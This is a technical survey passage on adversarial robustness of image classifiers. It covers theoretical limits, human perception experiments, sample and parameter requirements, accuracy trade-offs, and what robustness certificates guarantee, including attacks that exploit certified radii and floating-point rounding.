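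The CLIP classifier resizes every image to 224 × 224, so the network receives the same number of values whatever the image's original size. On Food-30, the squared change needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier was still 6.5 times smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. This is probably because larger images let the attacker draw finer patterns than an enlarged 64 × 64 image can contain.

The same team also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. They proved that under the premises of the cube theorem, if every label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, an additional l2 distance of only about 1.5 is enough in any dimension. In the experiments, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed on average 3.8 times the squared change of ordinary attacks at 64 × 64, and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. The ratio also fell for Food-30, but for ResynthDB it ended slightly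 higher than it began. The theorem cannot explain these decreases, because the photographs do not satisfy its premises.

### Enlarged digits

Shrinking photographs removes detail as well as dimensions. To change the number of dimensions without removing detail, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the images in MNIST, the standard set of 28 × 28 handwritten digits. They proved that the l2 step needed to fool every possible classifier on the enlarged images grows in proportion to image width.

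Adversarially trained networks followed this rule, as the l2 change needed to fool them doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and doubled again at 112 × 112. Ordinary networks instead became far more vulnerable as the digits grew. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this weakness to training, because the digits contained the same information at every size and the networks differed only in their last layer.

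Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that photographs are more varied and fill more of the space than digits do, which would lower U and make any classifier less robust. This is plausible, but the experiment does not measure U, and photographs are also harder to learn, which could explain the difference too.

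### How fast real error regions grow

Concentration can be measured without estimating density or volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searches for a region that contains a given share of the images and takes in as few others as possible when it expands. If images were as concentrated as the theorems assume, every region with that share would cover nearly all of them after a small expansion.

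The researchers built regions of images where a classifier could be wrong. For l-infinity changes, they drew boxes around the densest clusters of training images and used everything outside the boxes as the region. For l2 changes, they built the region from balls. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contained 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% after they expanded it by 8/255 in l-infinity distance. A classifier that was wrong only in the original region would be right on about 82% of test images under any l-infinity change of up to 8/255.

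The gap between theory and photographs was even wider for l2 changes. Expanding another region by an l2 distance of 0.49 increased its share of CIFAR-10 images only from 5.14% to 5.83%. If images filled the cube evenly, any region that started at the same size would grow to at least 34%.

For a fair comparison with trained networks, Mahloujifar and colleagues also chose regions containing about the same share of images as the networks misclassified without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a region with 14.22% of the images grew to 29.21% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while an adversarially trained network's error rose from 12.70% to 52.96% under attack. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, where the region grew to 8.28% and the network's error under attack was 10.70%. Concentration could therefore explain most of the network's error under attack on MNIST, but not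 on CIFAR-10.

These regions give an upper limit on how much the images concentrate, and a better search could only lower it. The proof that the method eventually finds the true value requires the number of images to be the fourth power of the number of boxes. For the 40 boxes used on CIFAR-10, that is 2.56 million images, but the training set has 50,000. The measured regions are still valid examples, but nobody knows how to train a network whose mistakes all fall inside one of them.

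### The distance between classes

The other part of the condition for robustness is separation between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class in four datasets. The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255. The smallest distance was about seven times the attack limit for MNIST and about three times for a dataset of photographed house numbers. For Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into broader classes, it was 0.180, or 36 times the attack limit used. Before measuring, the researchers set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

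If whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is robust to changes of up to r, because the changed image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. With the CIFAR-10 distance, r would be 0.106, or 27 grey levels.

The argument's weak point is that it infers the distance between classes from the distance between sampled images. Two different photographs nearly always differ strongly in at least one pixel, even when they show the same thing, so a large l-infinity distance between samples is unsurprising. The smallest distance can only shrink as more images are added. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness on all images of a class, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. The classifier in the proof also needs to know the distance to every possible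 image of a class, which nobody can calculate from the training images alone.

### The appeal to human vision

People recognize photographs despite faint changes. Pal and colleagues and Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, both treat this as evidence that robust classifiers are possible. The argument requires people to withstand the worst small change, not only typical ones. Researchers cannot calculate a gradient for a person's visual system, so they use neural networks to design changes and test whether people respond to them. Even if people don't respond to the changes tested, a more harmful one may exist.

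*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that image changes which fooled many networks also influenced people who saw the images only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this with 38 participants and changes of up to 32 grey levels. The participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with these changes than with the same pattern added upside down.

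They also removed the time limit and showed pairs of altered copies of one picture, with changes of 2 to 16 grey levels. In one experiment, about 400 participants chose which copy looked more like, for example, a cat, although the picture showed something else. Participants chose the copy altered to make the networks label it a cat 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect is reliable, but participants had to choose, and a slight preference is very different from mistaking the picture for a cat. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and networks agreed weakly on adversarial images, and that this agreement fell to near chance in experiments with stricter controls.

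Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects when they used adversarially trained networks to design the changes. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With an l2 change of 30 in 150,528 dimensions, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the change was designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

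An l2 change of 30 is about 20 grey levels per value if spread evenly, which is usually visible. It is ten times the l2 limit used to train the network that generated the changes. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled the adversarially trained networks. People are therefore more robust than these networks, but by much less than earlier experiments with ordinary networks suggested.

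Some smaller changes may also alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 that made a network misclassify them and "not infrequently" changed how people perceived them too. This observation is preliminary, but it casts doubt on the assumption that such changes never affect the true class.

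The argument from human robustness still holds in a weaker form. The lower bound of 10¹³⁸ on U assumed that people can still recognize an image after any l2 change of up to 10. If they can do so only for changes of up to 3, the bound drops to about 2 × 10¹³, which still rules out an even spread. The argument does not show that robustness at much larger radii is possible, and the experiments do not establish the exact radius at which human recognition begins to fail.

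### Data, architecture or training

The results on enlarged digits rule out dimension alone as the cause of vulnerability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the cause is the geometry of real images, the architecture of neural networks or both, and the other experiments suggest that training also contributes.

Data geometry may still explain the decline with resolution, because localized classes can lie close together. The decline was steepest for ResynthDB, where the classes may differ only in faint traces left by the image generators. If a small change can erase those traces, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. This explanation is less convincing for images of seeds and food, whose classes people can tell apart by shape and colour.

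The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. All four designs became more vulnerable at higher resolution, so the problem is not specific to one of them, but they could share a weakness. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result that untrained networks with random weights become more sensitive as the input dimension grows, which suggests that some of the vulnerability exists before training.

The evidence is most direct for training, since adversarial training restored the expected scaling on enlarged digits with the same data and design. Training may also have contributed to the decline on photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a training attack of at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had that l2 length, as is usual for this attack, the attack never moved an image by more than 2. Spread over all the values in an image, that distance is 6.25 times smaller per value at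 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. But undefended networks showed a similar decline, so the limit on the training attack cannot fully explain it.

Yang and colleagues found that the most robust methods they tested performed much better on training images than on new ones, which is another sign of a training problem. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. A robust classifier may therefore exist that current methods fail to learn. Prach and Lampert proved that for some tasks, learning a robust classifier requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with dimension.

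## Limits set by training data, model size and ambiguous labels

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, developers must find it from a limited number of labelled images and fit it into a network of limited size. Some images also have no single correct label, which limits every classifier. Exact theorems about these limits exist for artificial data. Applying them to photographs is much harder, and one published upper limit on accuracy is lower than the accuracy that trained networks already appear to reach.

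### How many examples robust learning needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning on a simple artificial task. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions this noise can be larger than the signal. One coordinate then reveals little about the class, but all of them together identify it.

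Ordinary learning needs only one labelled example. That example, with its sign reversed if it belongs to the second class, can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. When this classifier scores a new point, the copies of θ in the weights and in the point together add d to the score, towards the correct class. Their noise terms add a random amount of about σ²√d. Even at the largest allowed σ, this random amount is a small fraction of d, so the classifier is right at least 99% of the time.

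An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights taken from one example are mostly noise, so this sum is roughly dσ, and the attack succeeds when ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so stopping the attack requires n to be at least about ε²σ². Because σ² is proportional to √d here, this bound is proportional to ε²√d.

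Schmidt and colleagues proved that this average has a robust error of at most 1% if n is at least a constant times ε²√d, for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. They also proved that no other method can do much better. Suppose σ is a constant times d^(1/4) and θ is drawn at random from a standard Gaussian. If n is at most another constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is about the error of always giving the same answer.

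A robust classifier exists in this task, since θ would work as the weights, but the learner has too few examples to find θ. The extra data needed grows much more slowly than in the tasks for which Prach and Lampert proved exponential growth. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, √d is about 388, so at ε = ¼ the product ε²√d is only about 24, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem shows that robustness can require more data, but it does not give the number of photographs a developer would need to collect.

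The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. In a second task, every value is either +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so the extra examples are no longer needed. Rounding also greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white. Photographs have many intermediate brightness levels, so this method does not extend to them.

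Schmidt and colleagues described a network that, under attack, fitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs but classified only 47% of test images correctly. They suggested that the dataset might be too small. Developers have since raised test accuracy under attack by training on tens or hundreds of millions of images from generative models. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.9% with real photographs alone and 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated.

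The generators were trained on the same 50,000 photographs, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists classifiers trained this way as using no extra data. A lower bound like that of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning procedure, including one that first trains a generator. If 50,000 photographs had been too few to exceed 47%, generated images could not have helped. The earlier limit was therefore at least partly due to the training method.

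### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is small, small perturbations cannot move the network's scores far. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting n noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant takes about n times d parameters, whereas fitting them without this restriction takes only about n. Their theorem has three premises:

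- The network's output depends smoothly on its p parameters, and none of the parameters is extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over them: it differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Evenly spread points on a sphere or in a cube qualify if typical distances are scaled to about 1.
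- The labels contain noise, with a variance s² that the inputs cannot explain.

If the network's mean squared error on the training data is ε below s², its Lipschitz constant is at least about (ε/s)·√(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Suppose the labels are randomly +1 or −1, and we choose one function before seeing them. To fit the labels, the function must be +1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from taking both values often, so it takes one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A network with p parameters behaves like a collection of N functions with log N close to p, because nearby parameter settings give nearly the same function. A fit is therefore very unlikely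 unless L² is at least about nd/p.

About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a smooth function that fits every label by placing a small bump at each training input. Specifying it takes n(d + 1) numbers, but its output is zero away from the training data, so it would be useless on new images. Having enough parameters therefore does not ensure that a network is robust on images it has not seen.

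ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images. If d is the full 150,528 pixel values, the law requires about 1.9 × 10¹¹ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke instead counted 14 million images and assumed that the effective dimension was about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. Their estimate was 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust networks for ImageNet might not exist yet because networks were too small. With 1.28 million images and the same reduction in dimension, the requirement falls to about 2 × 10⁹ parameters.

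Bubeck and Sellke use a smaller dimension because photographs probably lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. If the surface has enough positive curvature everywhere, the law holds with the surface's own dimension in place of d. One published estimate for ImageNet is about 40, which would lower the requirement to 51 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke doubt that such estimates can be used directly, because a surface of small extent behaves as if it had more dimensions. They also made what they call a highly speculative comparison with experiments on MNIST, where networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law gives 1 to 10 million parameters for an effective dimension of 15 to 150.

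For ImageNet, the possible requirement therefore ranges from 51 million to 190 billion parameters, which is too wide to test. The proved constants are also much weaker than the rule of thumb. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version in which the Lipschitz constant is at least (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)), where Q replaces the parameter count. Even with ε = 1, c = 1 and the literal ImageNet dimension, this bound exceeds 1 only if Q is below about 735,000.

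The premises of the law of robustness are also doubtful. Mahloujifar and colleagues found regions of CIFAR-10 images that expand slowly, which suggests that photographs are far from isoperimetric in the full pixel space. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry premise but still assumes noisy labels. No version of the law can keep the full factor of d for all data, because if well-separated images lie in a flat k-dimensional slice of the space, the construction with bumps needs only about nk parameters. The law also does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise. Robustness requires only that the network be stable near real images, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures its steepest slope anywhere. Larger networks tend to be more robust, and some certified networks now have a billion parameters, but the law does not set a usable minimum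 size.

### Ambiguous labels

A blurred photograph may show a cat or a dog, and even the best possible classifier will sometimes guess wrong. The error rate of that classifier is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argued that robustness increases this unavoidable error, because each image must share its label with everything within the permitted radius. For CIFAR-10 and l-infinity changes of up to 2/255, they calculated that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The calculation has four steps:

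1. Estimate how densely each class fills the space by placing a smooth bump of probability on every image and adding the bumps up. This is called kernel density estimation.
2. Blur each class by spreading its density evenly over all changes of up to 2/255.
3. Assign each point to the class that is most probable there after blurring.
4. Count as lost all the blurred density close enough to a border between classes for a change of 2/255 to cross it. Elsewhere, count the remaining chance that the most probable class is wrong.

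The method gave a plausible result on an artificial two-dimensional task with known densities, where the ceiling was 85.72% and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy that Zhang and Sun cite is 62.84%, from 2023, which is also below the ceiling. This is weak support for the ceiling, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy. Researchers also tend to test certified training on small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network at this radius.

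Attack results are strong evidence against the bound. Wu and colleagues' best network keeps 74.97% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a perturbation size of 8/255. An image that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. For the bound to hold, about 750 of the images classified correctly under attack would need an undiscovered adversarial example within 2/255, a quarter of the distance searched. This is possible but very unlikely.

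CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, 27 times the radius. The estimated overlap between classes therefore depends heavily on the width of the bumps used in the density estimate, and the right width is hard to determine from the images.

The formula can also fail when the densities are known exactly, because it measures losses among images that the blur has already moved. Suppose a single value separates two classes, one entirely below −1.25ε and the other above 1.25ε. A boundary at zero then classifies every image correctly, even after changes of up to ε. But blurring extends the classes to within 0.25ε of zero, and the formula counts all the blurred density within 0.75ε of zero as lost, so it predicts some unavoidable error even though this boundary makes none.

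Ambiguity is a more serious problem at larger radii. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that fooled their best network under attack at 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the altered images, and the team judged from their answers that 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%.

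A classifier could exceed this 90% figure, because the benchmark scores answers against the original label and would still count "horse" as correct after the image has come to look like a deer. The attacks were also designed for one network, and three raters from the research team are a small sample. But the study shows that part of the remaining error at 8/255 comes from images whose original label is no longer a reasonable answer.

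### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. On the paper's fitted curve, the l-infinity distance needed for an attack falls by about half as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. This doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable, since better training might improve both accuracy and robustness.

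Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is a small number. Each of these d features is nearly useless alone, but if η is at least 3/√d, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η can reverse the means of all d weak features, so that their average usually has the wrong sign.

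When an example with the true label +1 is attacked, its strong feature usually still indicates +1, but its weak features indicate −1. An unaltered example with the label −1 has the same combination of features in the 5% of cases where its strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier must output −1 in those cases, so it also outputs −1 for the attacked example. This combination is 19 times as common under attack as it is naturally (95% against 5%), so a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

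More data cannot remove this conflict, because it is part of the task. Photographs may or may not have the same structure. Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes are well separated, but the distances they measured between sampled images cannot rule out the conflict described by Tsipras and colleagues. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, with d = 150,528 and η = 3/√d, the attacker needs changes of only 0.015. Yet every pair among a million examples would almost certainly differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, even though no classifier for this task is both highly accurate and robust.

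Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images on average, but the loss varies with the dataset and the type of change they are trained to resist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 3.5 percentage points for l2 changes of 0.5 and 7.6 points for l-infinity changes of 8/255. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no accuracy was available for an ordinary network of the exact design.

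Clean and robust accuracy have nevertheless improved together. RobustBench lists an influential 2018 method with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the best network of Wu and colleagues has 95.76% and 74.97%. Its clean accuracy is above the 94.78% of the ordinary network listed on RobustBench but below the 99.5% of the best ordinary networks. Current robust training methods therefore still reduce clean accuracy, but the shrinking gap suggests that much of the loss is not inherent in the images.

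### What adversarial training achieves now

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with scale by training networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the loss with the formula A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays constant. E corresponds to a plateau of about 90% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, close to their estimate of human performance.

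Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude, and it covers only one family of convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues used a transformer instead and reached 74.97%, which appears to be the best published result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For l2 changes of 0.5, their best result was 86.06%.

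These figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy, so they could still fall. A network using a method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench lowered that score to 73.10% after an attack adapted to MeanSparse succeeded on more images. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first, with 73.71%.

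The highest published accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack appears to be 71.0%, for perturbations of up to 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported this result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 11.4 points above the previous record. They used a transformer with about a billion parameters and more than a billion images from the web. To limit the computation, they trained first on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images.

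Certified accuracy has been much lower at the same radius. A 2020 network in RobustBench, trained to be easy to certify, has 32.24% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so nearly all the images that survive the attack are also certified. The much larger gap to 74.97% comes from the network itself, which classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

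## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 means that a program has produced a certificate, or proof, for 3,224 of the 10,000 test images. For a classifier f and an image x, a certificate proves only that f(x′) = f(x) for every altered image x′ that the threat model allows. It does not prove that f(x) is correct, and it does not cover other images or changes outside the threat model.

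### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an image and a radius, and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the classifier is robust whenever the verifier returns "robust", and complete if the verifier returns "robust" whenever the classifier is robust.

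Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "robust" is complete. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no harmful change is also complete in this sense, because a robust image has none to find, but it is unsound. Brau and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a complete verifier must also produce a counterexample for every image that is not robust. A sound verifier that meets this definition always determines whether an image is robust.

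For safety, soundness matters more. An incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust images, which lowers certified accuracy but leaves every issued certificate true.

Robustness is also different from ease of certification. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary, so computing a certificate takes almost no work, but the certified radii may be tiny. A network may be very hard to fool even though no known method can prove it.

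### Stable but wrong

A certified answer can still be wrong, even when the classifier assigns it high confidence. Certifying that the answer is correct would require knowing the true label when the classifier is used, and Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close to this.

An attacker can deliberately make a classifier certify a wrong label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed an attack to produce a wrong label with a large certified radius. The attack penalizes changes to the image that are rough, shift the overall colour, or affect red, green and blue differently, but it does not limit their l2 or l-infinity size. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can be hard to notice even when the change is much larger than the certified radius.

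One of the attacked classifiers labels an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and certifies a larger radius when more copies get the same label. The attack therefore altered the image to move 400 noisy copies towards the same wrong class. The classifier labelled one attacked image of a black swan as a hook and certified a large radius. The table gives the average certified l2 radius for unaltered images and for attacked images with wrong labels.

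| Images | Noise level σ | Radius, unaltered | Radius, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii than the answers for unaltered images at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at the lowest noise level, and by a negligible margin, although the paper's text claims larger radii throughout. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, so a fuller search might find wrong answers with larger radii.

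Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks certified by bounding the outputs of every layer. For eight large CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist l-infinity changes of 8/255, the verifier certified the right label for an average of 29% of unaltered images and a wrong label for 33% of attacked images.

All these certificates are true, because the attacker moved each image farther than the certified radius. A certificate for a received image proves that the classifier would have given the original the same label if the original lies within the radius, but it doesn't prove that the original lies there. A large radius is therefore not evidence that an image is unaltered or that its label is correct. If a system trusts an answer more because of its radius, attackers can manipulate the radius as well as the label.

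The radius can even help an attacker, who knows that searching inside it is pointless. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates in its search. The attack produced the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%.

### One image and one threat model

A certificate with an l2 radius of 1 covers every change up to that size. But brightening a 224 × 224 colour picture by a single grey level is an l2 change of about 1.5, which is outside that radius. The classifier may well handle this change, but the certificate doesn't prove it. Stickers, rotations and changes of lighting need their own threat models.

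Certified accuracy is measured on test images, so its value for new images is a statistical estimate. In the earlier example, a prover certified 480 of 1,000 test images. If new images come from the same source, the expected certified share is between about 45% and 51%, allowing for sampling error. The estimate may be badly wrong for another camera or other weather. The prover can also run on each new image, but it can then prove only that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

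### What 99.9% confidence means

Some certificates come from a deterministic calculation, but those from voting rely on random sampling, because nobody can calculate the exact share of all possible noisy copies that the classifier would assign to the winning class. The certifier estimates this share from a sample and lowers the estimate to allow for sampling error.

At 99.9% confidence, the chance of an overstated radius is at most one in 1,000 for each image. This holds even for an image chosen by an attacker, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so on average up to 108 of them could receive an overstated radius. The error does harm only if the image is changed by more than the true radius but less than the stated one.

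Requiring higher confidence reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all n noisy copies get the same label and the permitted failure rate is α, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For 100,000 copies, this is 3.8σ at a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 3.5σ at one in a billion. The main practical problem is the number of copies, because certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took about 110 seconds on a graphics card from 2018.

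### Predicted radii and average guarantees

Two proposals from 2026 avoid most of this computation by weakening the guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote from a single run on the clean image. Let p(x) be the true share of votes for the winning class, and q(x) the share that the second network predicts.

To correct for overestimates, they run the full vote on a set of calibration images and choose an offset δ large enough to cover most of the errors. They prove that, for a new image from the same source, p(x) ≥ q(x) − δ with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β allows for sampling error in the votes and γ for the second network's remaining overestimates. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q(x) − δ), which is positive only if q(x) − δ is above one half.

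In the main experiments β + γ is 0.25, so the confidence is only 75%. This probability is also an average over images. If a third of all images receive a positive radius, the permitted failures could make up three quarters of those images.

If the system uses the second network, a more basic problem is that nothing limits how that network behaves inside the ball around x. When the radius is positive and the bound holds, the second network gives the same answer for x as the vote, and the vote would give that answer throughout the ball. But if an attacker alters the image slightly, the system runs the second network on the altered image, where it may answer differently. The calibration doesn't cover that image either, because an attacker chose it.

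The reported accuracies are also doubtful. At a failure rate of 1%, the offset is 0.76 for CIFAR-100 and 0.66 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Since q(x) cannot exceed 1, no image can have a positive radius with these offsets, so certified accuracy must be zero. But the paper lists 33.91% and 27.43%, the same as at a failure rate of 25%. Park and colleagues apparently calculated these accuracies without the offset, which undermines their main result that certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of full voting.

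Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, prove a guarantee that does cover attacked images. Their cheap test, or proxy, adds noise to the received image once and approves the answer if the network's top score exceeds a threshold. For every way of choosing an altered image x′ within radius r of the clean image x, they prove that

Pr[f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the proxy approves x′] ≤ α

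where α is 5% in most of their experiments. The probability is an average over future clean images, the noise and the choice of calibration images.

The method sets its threshold by running the computationally intensive voting certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. An attack within the radius can succeed only on images that this certificate rejects, so the method raises the threshold until the proxy rarely approves those images. An attacker could also make approval more likely, so the share permitted during calibration is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which is lower than α. With σ = 0.5, this share is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and 0.08% for a radius of 0.75. Even 500 images are too few to establish a share as small as 0.08%, so the basic method cannot certify anything at a radius of 0.75.

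On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full voting certified 70.1% of images using 2,000 network runs per image. The proxy approved 56.1% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to determine the label. At a radius of 0.5, full voting certified 54.7% and the proxy approved 29.0%.

The 5% limit is a share of all images, so the error rate among approved images can be higher. If 56.1% of images are approved, up to 8.9% of those approvals could be false, and if 29.0% are approved, up to 17% could be. The guarantee also allows failures to be concentrated in one class. If stop signs make up 1% of the images, an attacker could cause every stop sign to be misclassified and approved, and these errors would be only a fifth of the number permitted.

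A certificate in the strict sense is a proof about one given image, and neither proposal provides one. The proxy guarantee is useful where an occasional false approval is tolerable, and Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using it to audit large datasets and for monitoring. An average over other images is a weak basis for a single safety-critical decision.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

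Even a deterministic certificate can fail on a real computer. Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding gives 1. The deployed network therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof, and that function can change with the order of operations.

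*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside certified radii even for linear classifiers, where the formula for the distance to the decision boundary is exact. Its remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up.

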